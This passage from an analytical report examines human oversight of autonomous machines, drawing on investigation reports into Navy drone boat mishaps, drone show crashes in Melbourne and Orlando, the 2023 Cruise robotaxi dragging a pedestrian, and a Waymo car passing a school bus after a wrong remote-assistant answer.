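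Fleets can also change size during a mission, as robots break down or new ones join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. But people tended to report a heavier workload when the swarm had just shrunk than when it had just grown to the same size, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. When the number changed by eight, this difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think a large change makes people start afresh. But they had predicted that larger changes would move workload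 ratings further from normal, and the ratings instead moved closer, so the explanation needs a new test.

The accuracy result matters more for oversight, because an operator who suddenly has many more robots to watch is probably already dealing with a problem. But the task was artificial, since a real system could usually detect a missing drone automatically, and participants never had to decide what to do about one.

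Another approach is to rely less on the operator to catch dangerous actions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which separate software checks every consequential action against fixed limits before it goes ahead. The person sets the goals and can override the system. The system has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation. Such checks could act much faster than a person, but they only enforce limits that someone thought to write down.

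### Drone boats off California, 2025

The US Navy wants fleets of autonomous boats that can move in swarms without human command. This is more ambitious than Ukraine's sea drones, which people mostly steer by remote control. In the summer of 2025, two of the Navy's tests in California went wrong.

In June, support vessels were towing drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies out to sea. The drone boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that quotes Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. One drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, Reuters reported in August 2025. The captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

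This was runaway behaviour, and it may also have involved mode confusion, if the crew believed the autonomy was off when software could still control the engine. The captain was in a particularly bad position to intervene, with little time to act and a towline connecting the two boats.

The following month, a drone boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous vessels. While Navy operators were trying to diagnose the software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave, riding over the stationary boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its way. Competitors BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats.

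The stalled boat became an obstacle for the moving one, but the fan-out formula would treat the two boats as separate jobs. The fault may also have drawn the operators' attention away from the moving boat, which was about to cause the damage. Reuters does not report whether anyone tried to stop the moving boat or had a control that would have stopped it.

A person with direct knowledge of the incidents told Reuters that both involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

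The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the incidents. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Tests are meant to expose faults before boats enter service, so two accidents do not prove the programme is unsafe. But neither L3Harris nor the Pentagon spokesperson explained why a boat under tow accelerated, or what its crew could have done to stop it.

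## The drone shows in Melbourne, 2023, and Orlando, 2024

In a drone show, hundreds of small drones with coloured lights form moving pictures in the sky. One pilot is responsible for the whole swarm but doesn't steer it. Each drone follows its own stored list of positions, times and colours. After take-off, the pilot has little to do unless something goes wrong, whereas the commanders at Fort Campbell had to keep choosing new tactics. Fan-out therefore sets no obvious limit on the size of the swarm.

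Two 500-drone shows failed within seconds of launch. On 14 July 2023, strong wind over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne brought down most of the drones, and nobody was hurt. On 21 December 2024, drones collided over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy.

### Before the launch in Melbourne

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau had unusually good evidence because the pilot's computer recorded its screen and the crew's conversation, starting 50 minutes before launch. The bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, published in July 2025, reconstructs the evening from this recording.

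The drones weighed 725 grams each and could fly in winds of up to 29 km/h. They flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so each had to be almost exactly in its programmed position. The night before the show, the pilot found the wind above the limit and cut a planned test to a short hover by ten drones.

Deciding not to launch was harder on the night itself. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind. The harbour authority had closed the water for 15 minutes from 6.30 p.m. for the ten-minute show, and had refused the company's request for a later slot, when the forecast was better. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to see a show for the first time.

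The copilot was supposed to deal with the client and the helpers, but had flown only one show in the previous six months and admitted to being "rusty". The pilot therefore took over some of these tasks. A boat with a 15-metre mast was also moored beside the launch area, so the pilot had to move the show's flight path, which the pilot had never done before. The colleague who knew how to do it called back eight minutes late. Moving the path took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the process would have needed about five.

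Meanwhile, a helper measured the wind at ground level. At 5.54 p.m. the pilot mentioned several gusts of 29 km/h, which was the limit. The crew expected the wind to ease before the show, although the forecast for an airport about 11 kilometres away predicted no easing until 10 p.m. At 6.17 the reading was 26 km/h, and the pilot asked what the wind was like at the height where the drones would fly. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock, and nobody measured the wind again.

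The company's wind plan, which it had updated five weeks earlier, allowed the pilot to send up one drone first to test the wind. The ATSB thought this would very probably have shown that conditions were unsuitable. The pilot did not know that the plan included this option, and neither crew member realised that the wind plan was attached to the event plan. The checklists crews used did not mention it. One checklist called for a wind reading every five minutes during the last half hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity", so the check was most likely to lapse when the pilot was busiest.

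The last item before launch was about the pilot's confidence. The pilot answered "terrified", perhaps as a joke. The copilot said the wind had died down, and the pilot launched.

### The swarm moves on

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | Pilot commands the launch, starting a ten-second countdown |
| 6:30:42 | Copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position |
| 6:31:05 | Pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
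| 6:31:11 | Swarm starts moving to the show area |
| 6:31:33 | Pilot sees the highest drones falling into one another |
| 6:31:36 | Copilot says to pause the show |
| 6:31:43 | Pilot commands the swarm to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 6:31:48 | Second hold command reaches every connected drone; first autopilot failure appears |
| 6:32:30 to 6:32:50 | Computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

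The drones rose into ten layers of 50 above the launch site, where the wind was already over their limit. They then moved out over the water because nobody had stopped them. Like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, the pilot could only stop what the system would otherwise do by itself. About half a minute passed between the copilot mentioning the errors and the swarm leaving, and the pilot spent part of that time warning bystanders.

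Over the next 40 seconds the wind rose to 67 km/h, more than twice the limit. Drones ran their motors at full power and tilted as far as 53 degrees, but could not hold their positions. Some dropped from the upper layers into the lower ones.

By the time the hold command arrived, the drones could no longer hold position. According to the manufacturer, Damoda, their motors could not produce enough lift, so they drifted up and down and slowly sank. Most were still listed as holding position when the computer lost contact with them. As with the Reaper in 2017, the display confirmed the command without showing whether it had worked.

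The pilot then tried to bring back the drones that were still connected. The last one returned just under ten minutes after launch. The other 427 were in the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them.

### The number in the corner

The pilot's screen showed the wind speed throughout the flight. The software calculated it from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed the highest value in the top right corner. Neither pilot knew the reading existed until a colleague pointed it out afterwards. The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show when the wind reached the limit if they had seen the reading.

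The reading was new in the version of the software that the company received around April 2023. The company's pilots had taken a course on the old version, but they learned the new one through practice flights and occasional advice from Damoda. Pilots had to be retested for a new type of drone but not for new software, so a pilot could fly shows for up to two years before anyone checked whether they understood the new version.

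The software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The ATSB recommended that Damoda add one, but did not count its absence as a cause of the accident, because it could not tell whether an alert would have made the crew understand what the wind reading meant. That caution is reasonable, but Damoda had less excuse for omitting an alert than it suggests, because the software already used pop-up warnings that the pilot had to acknowledge, for example when a command failed to reach the drones. Damoda said that pilots should watch the reading themselves, but also that an alert was technically possible and that it was considering one.

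The software needed at least one active drone to calculate the reading, so the reading could not have prevented the launch unless the crew had sent up a test drone. But it could have given the pilot a reason to stop the swarm before the drones left the launch site.

The company now has two approved pilots at every show, flies single drones to test the wind, and limits interruptions before launch. It has also added several go/no-go points to the launch sequence, which could be the most useful change if the swarm waits at each point for the pilot's approval. An unsure pilot could then keep the swarm over the launch site by doing nothing. The company has also improved its training, according to the ATSB's news release *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025).

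### Green lights in Orlando

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a data problem in Orlando, where the weather was clear and the wind light. Sky Elements was operating 500 drones, and about five would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime, then rebooted the whole fleet. After that, every system showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed.

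At take-off, the layers of drones rose unevenly. The drones had never received the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and the show's centre was not aligned with the launch site. As the drones moved into their first picture, some collided and fell. Thousands of people were watching, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*. A drone hit a boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

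The NTSB completed its investigation in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news story, the board found that the pilot had placed the show's centre about five metres from the right spot, which caused the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths. Several crossed during take-off. The board named the misplaced centre as the probable cause. WDBO's summary does not mention the missing file, so it is unclear how much the board still blames it.

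The pilot had also entered the wrong heading, which rotated the show by about seven degrees and brought it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. An error like this is hard to see near the point of rotation, because a drone ten metres from that point shifts by only 1.2 metres, while one 150 metres away shifts by about 18.

When the crew adjusted the show's centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. Even one drone with the old positions can fly into drones that have the new ones. The two that missed the update may have been the two that the crew removed, in which case the incomplete update did no harm.

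### What the two pilots could see

| | Melbourne | Orlando |
|---|---|---|
| The whole swarm | A wind reading that the crew did not know about; drones out of place overhead | Green status before launch; uneven layers at take-off |
| Single drones | The errors and current mode of each connected drone | Two drones that were not ready; readings from drones in flight |
| What the pilot needed to know | The wind was too strong for every drone | The show was in the wrong place |

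Before launch, the Orlando pilot saw a reassuring green status for the whole fleet. The preliminary report does not define green, but the status evidently did not mean that the drones had the right flight paths or that the show was in the right place. A status light reflects only the conditions its designers chose to test. If the software checks each drone against the show's settings and those settings are wrong, every drone can still pass.

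Melbourne's display had the opposite weakness, because it showed one problem as hundreds of separate ones. Each drone with an error had its own box on the screen, coloured red if the pilot had to act at once, orange if the drone would return by itself and blue if the pilot only had to monitor it. Being out of position counted as blue, which makes sense for one drone a metre off course. When nearly 400 drones are out of position together, something is wrong with the conditions they are all flying in, but the software still rated each drone separately.

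The boxes didn't all fit on the screen at once, and their window covered the map of the drones' positions. The crew saw the errors, and the pilot foresaw that drones might fall, but neither connected the errors with the wind. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the problem without comprehending it. Showing the number of drones with the same error next to the wind speed might have helped more than showing hundreds of accurate boxes.

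### Rescuing drones one at a time

The Melbourne pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but this time ten occurred within half a minute. The procedure was to order each affected drone back to the launch site, fly it by hand if that failed, and put it down in the water as a last resort.

Controlling drones individually works for one faulty drone in a healthy swarm. When the crew saw one drone flying away, the copilot took control of it and cut its motors on the pilot's order. The pilot gave that order 38 seconds after first seeing the drone. Even at five seconds per drone, the crew could have handled only eight between the successful hold command and the start of the mass disconnection. Handling 400 would have taken 33 minutes, but the drones could hover for about 26 minutes at most. Once the drones were offline, the pilot could not select them.

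Commands to the whole swarm are fast enough, but each has a drawback. Holding position takes more power than the Melbourne drones had. Sending every drone home at once would probably have caused many collisions, since the drones could not avoid one another. Landing puts each drone down on whatever is below it, which is expensive over a closed harbour and could kill someone over a crowd.

After the collisions, the Orlando pilot watched the remaining drones and their readings and let the show continue, because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be riskier. About 450 drones completed the show and landed safely. His decision was probably right, but he may have made it without knowing that the rest of the show was flying closer to the crowd than planned, since the company reported the rotation after reviewing the drones' logs.

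### Control before take-off

People made most of the important decisions before either swarm took off. They chose each show's position, heading, height and flight paths, drew the safety boundaries, set the wind limit and decided to launch. Once the drones were in the air, the pilots could hold them, recall them, land them, cut their motors or let them continue. They could not change the wind, and neither crew had a practical way to correct a misplaced show in flight.

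Before launch, the pilots also had minutes to think instead of seconds, but both crews spent much of that time on a different fault. The problems with the mast in Melbourne and the five drones in Orlando were obvious and urgent, since either would have stopped or spoiled the show if nobody had dealt with it. The crews could have found the wind at height in Melbourne and the wrong heading in Orlando before the drones flew only by checking for them.

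According to WDBO, the NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The company told the board that a chief pilot or second-in-command now checks them before each launch. It also said it has allowed more time for setup and expanded its training. A second person would have had a good chance of catching a wrong heading or a missing file, because anyone can check both against the plan.

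Melbourne shows the risk of relying on this alone. The copilot was the company's chief remote pilot, senior to the person in command, and told the pilot more than once that conditions were good enough. The ATSB thought this might have influenced the decision. A test drone would have given both of them a measurement to go by, whatever their rank. In Orlando, flying a few drones to the edges of the show before the audience arrived might have revealed the rotation.

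DroneDJ (2025) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended Sky Elements' permission to fly shows after the accident. In a statement carried by FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, the company wished the injured a full recovery and said that millions of people see its shows every year. Sky Elements is flying again, and in October 2026 it announced that it had staged seven large shows and set two world records, one for the most drones flown in a week (Sky Elements, 2026). Most shows evidently succeed, but neither the company nor the FAA has given a failure rate.

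### Fences and falling drones

The last protection for spectators is a geofence, a virtual boundary around the show. In Melbourne, a drone that crossed it was meant to turn back automatically, and to cut its motors if it stayed outside. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence. The ATSB does not say how many turned back, and it could not establish whether any flew beyond the wider zone closed to the public.

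That zone was too small. The company's rules required 70 metres for a show at the maximum permitted height of 120 metres, but the pilot's settings left 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty. Moving the show to clear the mast had also raised it to 126 metres, above that limit. The ATSB calculated that the zone should have been more than 100 metres wide in the wind the drones met.

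The failsafe landings also offer limited reassurance. Some drones, mostly those with the worst errors, switched to landing where they were, but most of the drones that ended up in the harbour seem to have come down because they were too weak for the wind. Spectators were safe mainly because the company had put the show over water and boats had kept the area clear.

In Orlando, the wrong heading moved both the show and its geofence closer to the audience, so a drone could be inside the fence and still be in the wrong place. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the fence's standard buffer from five metres to one, but the pilot had not updated his laptop, so the drones could stray farther before the fence took effect. The extra four metres mattered less than the 18-metre shift, but both errors used up space that was meant to protect the crowd.

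A geofence can also work as designed and still leave people at risk. In March 2025, a show in Durham, England, used 540 drones of the same model as in Orlando. One of them miscalculated its altitude, possibly because a worn motor was vibrating, and climbed to 196 metres, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB (2025)). Its motors cut out automatically when it left the geofence. A drone takes at least six seconds to fall from that height, and the wind can carry it sideways. This one landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear.

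## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving again without human approval, whereas the drone crew in Melbourne had about half a minute to keep its swarm over the launch site.

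Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published together in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car moved. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew much harsher conclusions from the same material.

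### From impact to final stop

At 9.29 p.m. the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was crossing Market Street on a green light with a Nissan in the lane to its left. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver then fled.

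| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | Travelling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hits her | |
| 0.78 before | She lands about 21 feet ahead; last moment at which braking would avoid her | |
| 0.25 before | Starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph | |
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph | |
| 0.23 after | Left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 after | Stops | |
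| 1.83 after | Moves off to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph | |
| 3.8 after | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement | |
| Within 5 after | Still pulling over | Connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 after | Registers a fault and begins to stop | |
| 8.8 after | Stops with her underneath | |

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. It also wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This seems to conflict with Exponent's calculation that the car could have waited two seconds after that moment and still stopped in time. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Its software had predicted that she would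 be out of the way before it arrived.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and how badly, then chose a response. A frontal collision with a person required an emergency stop. The software rated a side collision as less severe and had the car pull over to the outermost lane.

The software determined where the impact was from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying face down close to the bumper, where the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors used for this purpose. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and ordered a pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on to find another place to stop. If the software had had the correct position for either the woman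 or the lane edge, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. The car drove on anyway, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have solved the problem. A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them.

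The dragging ended early by luck. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the car stopped because its systems classified the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Nobody was watching the car before the crash. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second clip, and within five seconds they had live video and sound. One assistant later told a Cruise interviewer about seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one assistant declined an interview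 and the other did not reply.

Cruise's accounts of the timing differ. Luu notes that the morning after the crash, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved before the assistants connected. Two weeks later, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the assistants were connected while the car moved, but that the car had made the decision on its own.

They could not have prevented the dragging on either account. If they connected at five seconds, the car had already been moving for about three seconds and would begin to stop by itself 0.8 seconds later. Koopman (2025) estimates in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a remote driver called into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it and respond. Pressing a stop button requires less understanding of the scene, but even an instant command would only have shortened the end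 of the drag.

A safety driver in the car would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging. Koopman thinks one could have prevented it, and argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. Vasquez's case in Tempe shows that a safety driver does not always prevent harm, but a driver who felt this impact would only have had to keep a foot on the brake.

The remote link did help once the car had stopped. Arriving emergency crews used it to tell the assistants to keep the car still, and it did not move while firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. But a bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had.

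### Which movements should wait for a person

The industry must be right to make the onboard computer, rather than a remote assistant, responsible for safety when a risk is urgent. The robotaxi had 0.78 seconds to brake for the woman, and a car that first consulted an assistant in Arizona would hit many more people. A car also has to be able to protect people when its data link is down.

Pulling over was not urgent in this way, because the car had stopped on a street with a 25 mph limit, where staying put would mainly have blocked a lane. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Exponent's report gives this view some support, stating that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating".

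Waiting can cause harm after other crashes. If two cars bump on a fast road and stay in the lane, a third may hit them, and a stationary robotaxi can also delay an ambulance. Cruise's cars had drawn public criticism for blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. He also wants companies to be able to add staff quickly when a power cut or an earthquake means many cars need help at once. He warns against pressure to minimise requests for help, since a car can make fewer requests by taking risks without consulting a person.

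These drawbacks look small if the rule covers only collisions with something that might be a person. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation into Cruise, analysed 2,759 company reports about how its cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Only five involved a Cruise car hitting a pedestrian. Cars following this rule would also wait after hitting bins and traffic cones, but the delays would probably be a minor nuisance. A car that bumped another vehicle could still pull over by itself if there was no sign of anyone on foot. The rule would need an exception for places where staying is clearly worse, such as a railway crossing.

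Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

If the car needs permission to move, the assistant's decision can hurt someone. Koopman imagines that the car had waited and an assistant had told it to pull over, then missed the signs that it was dragging a person. Assistants sometimes give wrong answers, as one did to a Waymo car in Austin in 2026. But the San Francisco assistant would have had better evidence than the software did, as long as the screen showed the left-hand camera. A sensible design would require the assistant to check the views around the wheels before approving any movement. As with approval in the Patriot batteries, an assistant who was unsure or slow would then do no harm, because the car would stand still.

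### When the safe state is not safe

The car dragged the woman while attempting to reach its "minimal risk condition". The term is misleading because, as Koopman points out, the industry's standard does not require the lowest possible risk.

California's definition concerns a car whose automation has failed, or whose human driver has not taken over when asked. Cruise's scale of faults also measured how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over. With a more serious one, it would slow to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions, and if its main driving system failed completely, it would stop in its lane. This makes sense when the fault is in the car, but in San Francisco the car was working, so the software let it drive to a better spot, and the scale could not account for a person underneath.

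The car had already stopped when it began driving to find a safer place to stop. It should first have compared the danger of moving with the danger of staying. A short drive to the kerb is usually worth the risk after a tyre failure on an empty road, but almost any movement is worse than staying when a person may be under the wheels.

What counts as stopping also depends on the machine. A car can hold its position with the motor off, but a drone cannot, as the Nogales crash showed. A humanoid robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person it was about to hurt. It may have to kneel or sit before its motors switch off.

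### What Cruise told the regulators

Regulators oversee robots less directly than remote assistants do, and they depend on the company to tell them what happened. Even inside Cruise, word of the dragging spread slowly. The assistants had described the crash as a minor collision, and the company kept that rating for about two hours. A contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. At 3.45 a.m. an engineering director, Matt Wood, worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues. Nobody at Cruise seems to have interviewed the assistants until 10 October.

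More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. While preparing for the meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called it the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. Wood's home internet connection kept failing during the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruptions, noticed the second movement and asked about it.

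NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging, although the rules required them to describe what happened after the crash. The DMV did not receive the video until 13 October. Company staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, hours after senior managers had learned that it moved again.

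On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pullover, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless fleet everywhere, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

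Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise had sent the full video to one agency and shown it to several others on the first day, which is evidence against an intent to conceal it. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

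Later events count against the finding, at least for the written reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, settled for $112,500 after Cruise first offered $75,000.

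These sums were trivial for a company of GM's size, and losing the permits hurt far more. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations more because of how it handled disclosure than because of the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that GM had cut its spending on Cruise by January 2024. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

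## The Waymo car and the school bus in Austin, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan about the bus, received the wrong answer and drove past. There was no crash. After the dragging in San Francisco, Koopman had argued that a car in doubt should stay put until a person has looked at the scene. The car in Austin did wait for a person, but that person made a mistake.

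The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7.55 a.m. the bus was facing west in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

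While the Waymo car was stopped, three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the other lane before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, bringing the number of human drivers who passed the bus to five.

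This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### From request to answer

When a Waymo car sends a request for help, the company's system assigns it to an available assistant certified for that type of problem. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can rewind the video.

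In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the assistant answers it. As the car approaches a building site with oddly placed cones, for example, the question might be which lane they close. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path for it to evaluate.

Meanwhile the software keeps driving or waiting. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter to Senator Markey (2026) that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers. If an answer arrives, the software can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car. Because the exchanges are so short, each assistant can serve dozens of cars.

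Waymo measures how accurately and quickly its assistants answer. Anyone who makes a mistake immediately loses their certificate and has to retrain. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spent several days at one of the centres, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice. The audit is good evidence that the procedures are sound, but it doesn't show how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

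### Why "No" was a dangerous answer

The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "Yes" would answer both, but "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that the lights were off, or that the assistant could not see any lights. Driving on would be legal only in the first two cases. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No", or whether the screen offered a way to answer "not sure".

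Several things could have misled someone looking at the scene for a few seconds. A flashing light is dark part of the time. Cars were passing between the Waymo car and the bus, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The traffic also made it look as if the bus was not loading. A driver in the car would probably have seen the bus pull in and its lights come on. The assistant could have rewound the video to check, but staff have a reason not to do that if their employer measures their speed.

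A wrong "no" is much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be about to cross instead of keeping an empty car waiting until the bus leaves. It would be safer to keep the car still until an assistant confirms that the stop arms are in and no child is near the road. The car could then treat "can't tell", or no answer, as a reason to stay. Waymo's policy of retraining people after a mistake is sensible, but if the prompt stays the same, the next assistant can misread it too.

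The car could reject bad advice, but this safeguard did not help in Austin. In Waymo's example of the safeguard, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. In Austin, the assistant answered the one question that the software had been unable to settle. The bus was in another lane, so probably nothing in the car's path contradicted the answer.

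The software can still avoid collisions while following a wrong answer, and would probably brake for a child already in the road. But traffic has to stop for school buses because a child can step out from in front of one when it is too late for any driver, human or automated, to brake.

### When asking a person helps

An example with invented numbers shows when asking a person helps. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 1,000 school buses with their signals on. In 950 cases the software has high confidence in its decision, and in the other 50 it sends a question to a person. If the software had to decide those 50 cases alone, it would wrongly pass ten buses, an error rate of 20 percent.

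If the assistants answer 4 percent of the 50 questions wrongly, the cars pass two buses instead of the ten they would pass without asking. If the assistants answer 30 percent wrongly, the cars pass 15, more than they would without asking. Asking improves safety only if people make fewer mistakes than the software would on the cases it refers to them.

Overall error rates can be misleading here. Suppose the software also makes one mistake in the 950 cases where it is sure. Without help, it would make 11 mistakes in 1,000, or 1.1 percent. Assistants who are wrong 4 percent of the time look worse than that, yet asking them about the 50 cases where the software is unsure prevents eight of the 11 mistakes. Assistants can also look more reliable than they are. One who is right 99 percent of the time on clear pictures may do badly on these 50, because the assistant looks through the same cameras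 as the software, and the same glare or passing lorry may confuse both.

The right to reject advice changes the calculation a little. Let *h* be the assistants' error rate on the referred cases, *c* the software's own error rate on them, and *r* the share of the assistants' wrong answers that the software rejects, staying put when it does. Asking then helps if

*h* × (1 − *r*) < *c*

If the assistants are wrong 30 percent of the time, the software would have to reject a third of their wrong answers to break even. That seems a lot to expect in cases it referred to them because it could not decide.

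Waymo could also require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each is wrong 4 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in 625. Their mistakes would often be related, though, because both would be looking at the same picture. Keeping the car stopped whenever the software is uncertain would prevent all ten mistakes, but the car might then wait behind a parked bus with its lights off until the bus left.

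Waymo has the figures to do this calculation properly, at least for its assistants, but it has not published them.

### Violations that began in the software

Most of Waymo's school bus violations appear to have begun in the software, so the wrong answer of 12 January seems unusual. The company described the software fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

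Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The fault, as Waymo describes it, does not involve remote assistants.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, compared with Waymo's count of 12. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that its updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have had the update yet. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

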